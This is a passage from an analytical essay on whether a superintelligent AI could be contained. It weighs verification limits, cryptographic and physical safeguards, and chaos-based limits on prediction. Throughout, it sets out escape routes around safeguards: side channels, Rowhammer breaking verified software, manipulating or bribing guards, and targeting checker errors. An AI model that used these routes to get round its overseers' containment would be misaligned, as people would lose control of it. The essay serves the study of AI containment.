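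Newer impossibility results have the same scope as the old one. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that for any program that predicts whether AI agents are safe, someone could build an agent that it always misjudges. They reuse the `contrary` construction, replacing "stop" with "do something dangerous". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a related theorem about using an AI as the checker. If the AI never enters certain harmful states, and is an accurate and trusted judge of whether other programs do, it cannot be a human-level reasoner. This is a problem for any plan to have one AI give infallible verdicts on all others, but it doesn't prevent an AI from finding a correct proof about one of them.

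Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that Rice's theorem covers only arbitrary programs, and that people could in theory design a particular AI with the safety properties they want. He doubts that they will. He says that perhaps 100 of the 10,000 attendees at a leading machine-learning conference go to the safety workshop, and infers that about 1 per cent of researchers focus on safety. If those researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, the probability that one of them builds the first general AI is 10/109, or about 9 per cent. He concludes that the chance of having to deal with "an arbitrary AI" is roughly 91 per cent.

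The estimate is very rough, but the bigger problem is that "arbitrary" has changed its meaning. In Rice's theorem, it means that the checker must work for every possible program. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that nobody can verify it. Yampolskiy makes a good practical point that an AI nobody designed for verification may be extremely hard to verify, but this doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

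### An AI that may run anything

CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose their calculations for a reason, and a useful AI would do the same. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't operate within the limits that formal verification requires.

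Since then, companies have moved toward systems that are harder to verify. Franco and Gershenson point out that today's agents are language models connected to a computer, where they write and run code. Producing one piece of text is a bounded computation, but the loop of writing code, running it and reading the result has no built-in bound. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless tool and then, if the tool returns an answer, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the tool will halt.

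So the premise that the AI may run anything is close to true of products on sale, and making it false would have a drawback. Programmers routinely accept a drawback of this kind. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) observes that the type systems in compilers restrict how people may write programs, but make certain properties checkable before the program runs. Similarly, an AI could be allowed to write any code, while the computer runs only the code that passes a check.

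### Blocking when in doubt

Alfonseca and colleagues define a control strategy as one that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A safeguard that blocks everything doesn't meet this definition, even though nobody gets hurt. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that while the checker is running, you can't tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped the AI, which makes it "unusable". But a safeguard can keep a program switched off until the checker has cleared it. If the check never ends, the program goes unused and does no harm.

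Suppose the rule is that a program may run only if it comes with a proof that it never sends data over the network. Whoever wrote the program, human or AI, has to supply the proof. The guard only checks that each step follows from earlier ones, which always takes a finite time. Here is what happens to three programs:

- A program that sorts a list of names and contains no network instruction has a very short proof, so it runs.
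- A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and sends data if it finds one, is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has a proof, so it stays off, probably unnecessarily.
- `halt_harm`, with sending data as the harm and a `T` that halts, is not safe. No valid proof of its safety exists, so it stays off.

If the proof checker is sound, no program that breaks the rule ever runs, however clever its author. But the guard also rejects some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that some such rejections are unavoidable. Any checkable set of rules that is *n* bits long and never admits a forbidden program must exclude some permitted program of about *n* bits. He proposes a more modest goal for the guard, a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. The guard may admit or reject any other program.

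Some rules are harder to check than others. Watching a program for long enough will reveal a forbidden operation if the program ever performs one, although no amount of watching proves that it never will. Pérez-Acle shows that if the rule is instead that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, no general procedure can confirm all the violations either. The outputs of two runs with different secrets may match so far and differ later, and an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow.

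Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and concluded that the hard cases come from adversaries and seldom arise by chance. A superintelligence trying to escape is an adversary, so it could produce hard cases deliberately. But if the guard blocks whatever it can't verify, writing an unverifiable program doesn't help the AI escape.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, though in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their 2016 preprint did not include this concession, and in it they called containment impossible without the qualifier "total". If the error rate can be as small as you like, the theorem gives no reason to think that *c*, the probability that the safeguards fail, is high. However, an error rate is an average over many programs, and a hostile AI would look for the ones that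 the checker gets wrong. A guard that allows only programs proven safe is less vulnerable to this, because its only mistakes are refusals of safe programs.

### A million steps

Now suppose the guard stops every program after a million steps. To check whether a program does anything forbidden on a given input, the guard runs an isolated copy for a million steps. A laptop can do this in about a second, and the result is always right. The guard can handle `halt_harm` too, because the harm either occurs in the isolated copy or would come after the point where the guard stops the program.

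Real computers have a limit of this kind because their memory is finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If it is still running after 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without outside input, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for real computers is therefore solvable in principle, but this method can require too many steps to be practical. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10<sup>2466</sup> states.

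Without the premise of unlimited time and memory, the task becomes possible but can require a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about time-limited programs must use essentially the whole time limit on some of them. With one known input, this roughly doubles the computation, which a careful company could afford. Unknown inputs are a far bigger problem, because a program that will receive 300 bits from outside has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson show that even with limits on an agent's context, values and running time, deciding whether it is safe is "PSPACE-complete". This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of them.

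Fox also uses time limits to argue that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether we can detect intelligence. A machine that took a year to answer each question wouldn't count as intelligent, he says, so intelligence depends partly on how a program works. He thinks containment does too, since a program could leak a secret by writing it into memory and then erasing it, without ever outputting it. He accepts that both properties may be undecidable anyway. His objection doesn't apply to the `halt_harm` argument, which gets its result directly from the halting problem rather than through Rice's theorem.

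### Containment without prediction

So far "containment" has meant predicting what a program will do and acting on the prediction, but containment in the ordinary sense doesn't require a prediction. A prison wall stops a prisoner whatever he is planning. If a payment server rejects every refund above £100, an agent that has to go through it can't pay out more than that in one refund, even though no checker could determine for every possible agent whether it would try. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that monitors observe a program's effects only after it has run, when the damage may already be done. That is true of a monitor that only keeps records, but the payment server rejects the refund before any money moves.

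The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular barrier has weaknesses, which depends on hardware, software and people. It also limits what the AI can compute, which is relevant to the premise that the AI faces no mathematical limits. Someone still has to specify in advance which actions the barrier should block, which is easy if the aim is to block refunds but very hard if the aim is to prevent harm.

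### Harm, usefulness and neural networks

The proof uses `harm_humans` as a label for something that nobody has defined. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property harms them. Franco and Gershenson imagine a program that Alice considers safe, though it damages Bob, and another that both of them approve because neither can see that it hurts Eve. In practice, verification replaces harm with something definable, such as a list of forbidden operations. An AI could avoid every operation on the list and still provide the recipe for a "vaccine" that is really a pathogen. Franco and Gershenson also note that agents that are each provably safe on their own by such a definition can be unsafe together.

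A guard that blocks every program it can't prove harmless may also block nearly every useful one. Alfonseca and colleagues mostly assert this rather than show it, but the simulations don't refute it, because they tested random programs rather than useful ones. How much the guard would block probably depends on the kind of work. A mathematical proof and a sorting program with a precise specification are both easy to check, but nobody knows how to prove that a business plan or a piece of medical advice is harmless.

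Large neural networks are the hardest case in practice. The developers of seL4 designed it so that people could prove things about it, and they can state the purpose of each part. A large language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can say what most of them are for. The obstacles to proof are the model's size and the lack of any precise statement of what it ought to do. Undecidability is not an obstacle, since a single pass through the network is a bounded computation. Verification tools have worked on networks of a few hundred artificial neurons, such as experimental ones for preventing aircraft collisions. For today's largest models, the realistic targets for proof are the pieces of ordinary software around the network, such as the operating system and the gate that refuses forbidden operations.

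## The premise that no physical or mathematical limit matters

The halting problem limits how well people can check an AI's programs. Other mathematical and physical limits apply to the AI itself, and some of them might help the people guarding it. If such a limit made some safeguard impossible to defeat, the premise that every safeguard has a flaw would be false.

People who dismiss this possibility may have any of three claims in mind:

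- Nothing limits what a superintelligence can do.
- Limits exist, but they lie far above human level.
- No limit protects any safeguard that people could build.

Only the last of these supports the conclusion that no safeguard will hold.

Serious writers accept that a superintelligence would have limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that progress far beyond human level would not make an AI omnipotent, or guarantee feats such as rearranging matter at will with nanobots. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe a subtler assumption, that a superintelligence's power will be "practically unbounded", meaning that limits exist but make no difference.

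The claim that the limits are far above us is probably true of raw computing. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) notes that the speed of light and quantum uncertainty constrain any machine, but probably restrict an electronic one much less than biology restricts a brain. He is less sure about intelligence, which may have its own undiscovered limits, and he sees little reason to assume that these are far beyond us. People have already reached the limit in tic-tac-toe. In reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes Yampolskiy's further example of checkers, in which computers have worked out perfect play.

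People may be able to use a physical or mathematical limit in a safeguard even if the limit is far above human level. Adding a dial to a combination lock costs the owner very little and gives a thief ten times as many combinations to try. With enough dials, even a thief working at the fastest speed physics allows could not try every combination in the time available.

The existence of limits also doesn't show that an AI can be stopped. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* correctly argues that more intelligence can't overcome the limits of computation, logic and physics. But a limit protects a safeguard only if every way of defeating the safeguard would break the limit. The speed of light, for example, doesn't protect a house from burglars, because they can rob it without exceeding that speed. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same point about systems too chaotic to predict.

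### A cipher that no amount of thinking can break

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a three-letter answer, and an AI will see whatever she sends. She and Bob have met and written down the same three random letters, QMB, as a key. They number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. Alice adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of her message, subtracting 26 whenever the total is more than 25.

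| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Y (24) | E (4) | S (18) |
| Key | Q (16) | M (12) | B (1) |
| What Alice sends | O (14) | Q (16) | T (19) |

Bob subtracts the key and reads YES. The AI sees only OQT. It can easily try all 26³ = 17,576 possible keys, but then it gets every possible three-letter message, each exactly once. The key QMB gives YES, BQV gives NAY, and XWG gives RUN. Alice chose her key at random, so all the keys were equally likely and the AI has no reason to prefer one of these messages to another. In symbols, P(OQT | *M*) = 1/17,576 for every message *M*, so by Bayes' rule

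P(*M* | OQT) = P(*M*).

If the AI was 80 per cent sure before it saw OQT that Alice would say yes, it is still 80 per cent sure afterwards.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof in 1949 that the one-time pad is perfectly secret. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power. It therefore contradicts the claim that enough capability can defeat any safeguard, at least for this one task. No level of capability is sufficient to read the message from the ciphertext alone, because the ciphertext doesn't contain the information needed to recover it.

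Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as all the messages it protects. Alice and Bob must share the key secretly and never use any part of it twice. If they reuse part of it, an eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language. A codebreaker can often work out both messages from that difference. In the early 1940s the Soviet Union printed thousands of duplicate pages of its pads, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

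The pad also protects only secrecy. If the AI guesses that Alice said YES, it can replace OQT with DMZ, and Bob will subtract QMB and read NAY. The AI doesn't need the key to do this, because shifting a letter of the encrypted message shifts the decrypted letter by the same amount. The remedy, which also has a proof, is for Alice to add a short tag computed from the message and a second secret key, and for Bob to check it. An attacker without that key can only guess, and Alice can make the chance of forgery as small as she likes by using a longer tag.

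### The energy needed to try every key

Few people use one-time pads, because delivering the keys is a nuisance. Ordinary encryption, like the kind that protects a bank's website, scrambles any amount of data with a short key, usually 128 or 256 bits long. Normally only one key turns the scrambled data back into something meaningful, so an attacker who tries every key will succeed. According to a popular argument, physics rules out such a search.

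The argument uses Landauer's limit, which *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives as a minimum energy of *kT* ln 2 for erasing one bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the attacker's computer is in deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, and erases only one bit for each key it tries. That is very generous, since testing a key on a real machine takes thousands of operations. The energy needed to try all the 256-bit keys is then

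2<sup>256</sup> × *kT* ln 2 ≈ (1.16 × 10<sup>77</sup>) × (2.58 × 10<sup>−23</sup> J) ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>54</sup> J.

At its present output, the Sun would take about 250 billion billion years to produce this much energy. The universe does contain that much, and converting about 17 million stars like the Sun entirely into energy would supply it, but an AI that could do this would not need Alice's bank password.

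With a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 100 days. On Earth the attacker would also have to power refrigeration, which cancels the energy saved by running cold and raises the time to about 31 years. Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, so nobody is going to search 128-bit keys this way soon, but physics alone does not rule it out. Going from 128 bits to 256 makes the standard cipher, AES, take about 40 per cent more computation to use and multiplies the number of possible keys by more than 10<sup>38</sup>.

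Landauer's limit is much less useful for limiting an AI's intelligence. At room temperature, it would allow 100 megawatts to erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits a second, far more than any existing data centre manages. An AI could become vastly more intelligent than humans without coming near that limit.

### Why the energy bound covers only one attack

The calculation assumes that the attacker erases a bit for every key. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure and other irreversible operations, as *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) explains, and *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions reversible computing as an alternative. A reversible computer, which never erases information, would test a key, run the test backwards to restore its memory, add one to a counter and move to the next key. In principle, the energy lost per key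 can be arbitrarily close to zero, but nobody has built a large machine that works this way.

Reversible computers still need time. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, could perform at most about 10<sup>51</sup> operations a second. At one operation per key, such a device would take nearly 4 billion billion years to try all 256-bit keys. A device with the mass of a large asteroid could do it in a year, so known physics doesn't strictly forbid the search, but nobody has any idea how to build such a device.

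Quantum computers offer a different way to shorten the search. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps. For a 256-bit key this is about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which would take one machine about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion steps a second. A million machines would finish only a thousand times sooner. A 256-bit key would therefore remain secure against Grover's method. A 128-bit key would last roughly 500 years against one such machine and six months against a million.

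Computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's if all it can do is test keys. But a clever attacker won't restrict itself to testing keys, and the number of keys measures only how well a cipher resists an attacker who ignores its structure. The puzzle-book cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! ≈ 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 13 billion years. Hobbyists solve these puzzles quickly by using the fact that E is the most common letter in English and "the" is the most common word.

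Professional cryptographers can also miss such shortcuts for years. SIKE was an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, and its basic design had been public since 2011. In 2022, just after it reached the fourth round of an American government competition for new standards, two mathematicians used a theorem from 1997 to break it. Their attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

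After more than twenty years of public analysis, the best published attack on properly used 256-bit AES encryption is only about three times faster than trying every key, which makes no practical difference. This is good evidence that human cryptographers can't break AES, but much weaker evidence about a mind as far beyond theirs as theirs are beyond a mouse's.

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Finding an AES key belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Those that are also quick to solve form the class P. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* states, "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner", and most experts believe that P and NP differ. But this is a conjecture, and even a proof would show only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, not that finding an AES key is one of them.

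AI systems are already working on conjectures about computational hardness. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the products of today's most expensive AI runs. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles in NP grows exponentially with their size. A candidate refutation may contain a mistake, and even a correct one would not break AES or show that P = NP. But a correct refutation would mean that a widely held belief about hardness was wrong and that an AI discovered this before people did.

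Ordinary ciphers deserve a different kind of confidence from the one-time pad. Trying every 256-bit key is infeasible on any computer we now know how to build. But nobody has proved whether a quicker method exists, and we would expect a superintelligence to be good at mathematics.

### Alice and Bob against AIvan

The fullest attempt to build a defence on physical or mathematical limits comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are "both sensible and feasible". They hope to build defences that deny, delay or expose harmful actions so that people have time to respond, and they count such defences as reliable even if they are imperfect.

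One proposal is to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. An engineer starts with a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker knows, has and can do. The defence has three parts. Security primitives are basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, such as the one-time pad. Protocols are rules for combining primitives, such as how a sender tells the recipient which page of the pad she is using. Practices, such as burning each page after use, deal with real-world constraints so that people can follow the protocols.

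Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for primitives in three areas: computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. Their example has Alice sending Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. At first AIvan can discover keys stored on a computer, and its assumed powers then grow until it can invent new physics. As they grow, Alice and Bob add defences:

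1. They move their keys offline.
2. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, metal enclosures that block radio signals.
3. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are ciphers designed to resist quantum computers.
4. They switch to a one-time pad, with a key from a truly random source.

The order makes sense, but the post-quantum step relies on unproved hardness. In early 2022 Alice and Bob might reasonably have chosen SIKE.

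New physics couldn't refute Shannon's proof, which is arithmetic, but the proof assumes a random key, and whether a key is random can depend on physics. Suppose Alice generates hers by timing the decay of radioactive atoms. According to current physics, nobody can predict exactly when an atom will decay. If AIvan discovered how to, it could calculate the key, but this seems very unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that a superintelligence with a better understanding of physics would very probably not overturn laws we already know. For example, relativity improved on Newton's laws, but engineers still use Newton's to build bridges. The pad's security therefore depends on a theorem and some extremely well-tested physics, which is about as solid a basis as any safeguard can have.

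Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer forces the attacker to spend more time, computing power or energy, and makes detection more likely. That is true if AIvan has to get through every layer. But an attacker can choose its route, so the cost of the attack is

cost = min over routes *r* of (the sum of the costs of the layers on *r*).

A new layer of security raises the cost of an attack only if it lies on every one of the cheapest routes. The one-time pad makes the intercepted message impossible to decode, but AIvan will then try another route. If bribing Bob's cleaner costs £500, the attack still costs at most £500 after the pad is added.

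### Going round the primitive

Most real attacks on strong encryption bypass the algorithm rather than break it. Every security proof shows that an attacker fails if certain assumptions hold, so an attacker only has to make one of them false to void the guarantee.

The weakness is often in the equipment that runs a cipher. In 2023 security researchers recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. The power used by the phone's processor varied with the key, and this slightly changed the brightness of the light. An iPhone camera normally takes about 60 pictures a second, but it scans each picture line by line, which let the researchers take thousands of measurements a second. The phone was using SIKE, a cipher that other researchers had broken mathematically about a year earlier.

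Computers without a network connection can leak data too. In 2015 researchers wrote a program that accessed a computer's memory in patterns that gave off radio signals at mobile-phone frequencies, and a specially modified phone nearby picked up the signals. Faraday shielding is a sensible precaution against this if the enclosure stays closed while the computer is running.

The Rowhammer attack matters most for proofs about software. In this attack, a program rapidly and repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. Suppose engineers have proved that a program never writes to some part of memory. Even if the proof is flawless, the program can still change what is stored there, because the proof relies on the assumption that bits stay the same until something writes to them. A superintelligence could therefore escape from verified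 software without violating mathematics if the hardware doesn't quite match the engineers' description of it.

An AI could also get around a one-time pad through the people who handle it. Someone carries the pad, and someone can unlock the safe. The Soviet pads failed because people printed pages twice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", though they doubt that an AI could count on persuading them.

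A cryptographic primitive protects only what it was designed to protect. A one-time pad hides what Alice wrote to Bob, but not that she wrote to him or when, and it doesn't stop an AI from cutting the cable. An AI trying to poison a reservoir might not need the message at all.

Critics of the RAND proposal point out that people have already beaten the kinds of safeguard it recommends. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB sticks. Faraday cages and encryption fail if somebody can manipulate the people who use them. The critics see no reason to expect these safeguards to hold against a superintelligence when human attackers can already beat them.

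The critics also doubt that defenders could protect enough of the world. A hostile AI might attack power stations, water supplies, food or self-driving cars, or use weapons, perhaps including new ones that nobody has prepared for. Encryption would not help against a new pathogen. Security engineers need years to test and revise their defences, and rapid AI progress might not leave them enough time. Governments and companies that don't take the danger seriously may never start building defences. But the critics see one large advantage in defending the targets, because it would work against an AI built by anybody, including makers with no interest in containing it.

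Successful human attacks are strong evidence against safeguards of today's quality. They are weaker evidence against basing safeguards on physical or mathematical limits, because none of these attacks disproved a theorem. Stuxnet crossed an air gap that people were carrying USB sticks across. Engineers can respond to a leak once they know about it, for example by writing encryption software whose power use doesn't depend on the key.

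Defenders may not find the leaks before a superintelligence does. A modern phone contains billions of transistors, and nobody can list every physical effect that might carry information out of it. If Alice instead did the encryption with a pencil in an empty room, there would be far fewer ways for the key to get out. A security proof is therefore more useful when the equipment that carries out the encryption is simple, because an attacker has less to discover.

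### Which safeguards can inherit a proof

A proof about a cryptographic primitive carries over to a safeguard only under fairly demanding conditions. Someone has to define exactly what the AI must not do, such as "read this message" or "forge this command". The theorem has to cover every method of doing it, which rules out the Landauer argument because that argument covers only trying keys. People have to make the theorem's assumptions true in a real building and keep them true. The AI also has to be able to do its job without the secret.

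Some useful safeguards meet these conditions. Suppose a company's AI can reach the internet only through a gate that opens when it receives a command with a valid tag, and the key for making tags is on paper in another building. The AI's chance of guessing a valid tag is tiny, however intelligent it is. It may still find a bug in the gate's software, but the company doesn't need to know how good the AI is at codebreaking.

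The company can also split the key so that no one person holds it. If one guard has QMB and another has OQT, they can recover YES by subtracting the first from the second, but either guard alone has only three random letters. The proof that one guard alone learns nothing is the same as for the pad. Other versions let any three guards out of five recover the secret, while any two learn nothing.

| Safeguard | What mathematics or physics guarantees | What remains open to the AI |
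|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Nobody can learn the message from what Alice sends | Stealing the key, exploiting its reuse, blocking the message |
| Tag on a command | A forgery succeeds with a tiny probability that the designer chooses | Getting someone to issue a genuine command |
| Key split among several guards | Too few shares reveal nothing | Winning over enough guards |
| Output limited to *n* bits | The AI can choose between at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> messages | Doing harm with one of those messages |
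| Physical distance | No signal travels faster than light | Any plan that can wait for the signal |
| 256-bit cipher | Nobody has proved it secure, but trying every key is hopeless on any computer that anybody now knows how to build | A mathematical shortcut |
| Person or program that judges whether a plan is harmful | Nothing comparable | A harmful plan that looks harmless |

The guarantees in the first five rows hold at any level of intelligence, so the premise that no limit protects any safeguard is false. The table does not refute the weaker premise that no limit blocks every way around a safeguard while leaving the AI useful, so the argument for inevitable escape can still use it.

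Encryption also works best on information the AI doesn't need to see. An AI that repairs a company's software has to read the software, and an AI that gives medical advice has to send its answers to somebody. Cryptographers know how to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow for large programs, and the practical methods rely on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Somebody also has to decrypt the answer and decide whether to act on it, and no theorem protects that person from bad advice.

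## The premise of near-perfect prediction

An AI that tries to escape by giving someone bad advice has to predict, at least roughly, what that person will do with it. This is premise 3 of the six, that the AI foresees the effects of its actions well enough to use whatever flaw it has found.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument requires the AI to have a lot of foresight. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that AIs with bad aims would hide them until they had achieved "near-certainty of victory from the moment of their first overt strike". So the AI, like the people in his account, has to succeed on its first try. His nanotechnology example also depends on the protein supplier and the person with the beaker, but the AI has never observed them or their equipment and can't practice on them.

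Some stories require much more predictive ability. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which a boxed AI makes a remark to its operator, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument "ridiculous", but adds that few people's views depend on it.

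### How fast small errors grow

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this information. It would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson write that if the world is that predictable, we should expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to excel at anything.

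They reply with chaos theory. Laplace's intellect has exact data, but everyone else has approximate data, and in a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially. Let δ<sub>0</sub> be the error in your first measurement and δ(*t*) the error in your prediction after a time *t*. While the error is small, it grows on average like this:

δ(*t*) ≈ δ<sub>0</sub> e<sup>λ*t*</sup>

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. If Δ is the largest error you can tolerate, your prediction is useful until δ(*t*) reaches Δ. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

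*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>)

Because δ<sub>0</sub> is inside a logarithm, better measurement helps little. Suppose the error in a ball's position grows tenfold at every bounce, and you need to know where the ball is to within 10 centimetres. If you measure its starting position to a tenth of a millimetre, you can predict three bounces. If you measure a million times better, to about the width of an atom, you can predict nine. Another million-fold improvement would add only six more.

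*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly a small error grows when predicting the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks. If two possible paths are a small distance *d* apart when they reach a disk of radius *R*, they leave it at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. After crossing a gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next disk.

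Heninger treats the size of an atom as the limit in principle on how precisely you can locate the ball, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely you fix its position, the less certain its velocity becomes. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. You could locate an 80-gram ball to about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times finer than an atom, before the disturbance to its velocity mattered. But the extra precision would let you predict only about ten more bounces, so Heninger's main point still holds.

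An AI could still predict a lot about chaotic systems. After about ten days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do, and those averages are still informative. An AI planning an escape could count on winter being cold, but not on a thunderstorm on a particular afternoon next month. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably.

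The tone-of-voice plan requires exact predictions at every step of a long chain of events, with no corrections along the way, so chaos is a very good objection to it. The objection is much weaker against a plan that has few steps and still works if each goes slightly wrong.

### How chaotic people are

People are probably the most important thing for the AI to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on whether human behaviour is chaotic and describes the answer as "less clear than we had hoped". People are obviously predictable to some extent, but AI Impacts argues that some aspects of their behaviour are unpredictable even in principle.

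Some of the evidence comes from small groups of nerve cells. When experimenters flash a light at a retina slowly, it responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, only every other response is the same, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response becomes chaotic. Researchers disagree about whether the whole brain's normal electrical activity is chaotic or merely noisy. During an epileptic seizure it is clearly chaotic, and a prediction error doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error that doubled every 0.4 seconds would grow about 33 million-fold in ten seconds, but this growth rate is for seizures, not for the normal brain activity involved in decisions about AI safeguards.

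Behaviour is unpredictable in principle only if chaos amplifies random events at the scale of atoms until they affect what a person does. If the randomness averages out at some scale in between, it won't make behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts tentatively thinks that, in some circumstances, uninterrupted amplification is likely for at least some important part of the brain.

AI Impacts estimates that a simulated copy of a guard's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. If that is true, an AI couldn't try a thousand messages on the copy and send the real guard the one that worked. However, an AI trying to get out doesn't need to know the guard's exact thoughts. Two copies of a very strict guard might think about quite different things all evening and both leave the door locked. The question of whether he will open the door may therefore have a very large Δ in the horizon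 formula.

Con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter objected that many ordinary people are already very good at manipulating others. AI Impacts suggests looking at how well the most capable human brainwashing works, but says it hasn't yet done so. How persuasive AI systems are when measured is a separate question, which chaos in the brain doesn't settle.

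### Learning a lot from very little

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, even with good data. An AI in a box may also have very little data, but Yudkowsky thinks this would hold it back much less than people expect.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, and after about seven weeks people have received some 4.2 million bits. The bits form a picture from another universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Humans eventually work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and build nanomachines in their world. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens, who never suspect anything. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence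 watching a video of a falling apple would seriously consider general relativity as a hypothesis after three frames.

He accepts a limit: one more bit of data, he writes, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit applies to the average, so a single bit can sometimes eliminate more. If you are 99 per cent sure that a warning light will stay off and it comes on, you eliminate 99 per cent of the probability. But you would usually see it stay off and eliminate 1 per cent, so the average is only about 2 per cent. The average is highest, at one half, when you think the two outcomes are equally likely.

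This limit is very high. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from everybody alive, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion. A few pages of a guard's old emails contain many thousands of bits. Information theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be unable to learn much from a small amount of data.

If two hypotheses make the data equally likely, though, the data can't change the odds between them, however long an AI thinks about it. The same is true of the possible messages hidden by a one-time pad. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity give predictions for a dropped apple that differ by far less than one pixel, so the video can't be evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that Einstein's theory would be on the list of hypotheses, which may well be true. But an escape often requires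 knowing which item on a list is the right one. If a guard chooses a six-digit code by rolling ten-sided dice, an AI can list all million codes instantly and still has one chance in a million of guessing right.

Yudkowsky makes the same point himself: a bit can't convey anything about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In his story, the best scientists on Earth still have two rival theories after years of work on the first picture. They can rule one out only when a second picture arrives, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

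Almost every fact about a real building is related to something an AI has seen. The AI might infer what chip it is running on from how long its calculations take, or guess how guards behave from other companies' training manuals. It is least able to infer facts that somebody chose at random or that changed after its training data ended, such as a new alarm.

### How well anyone predicts people

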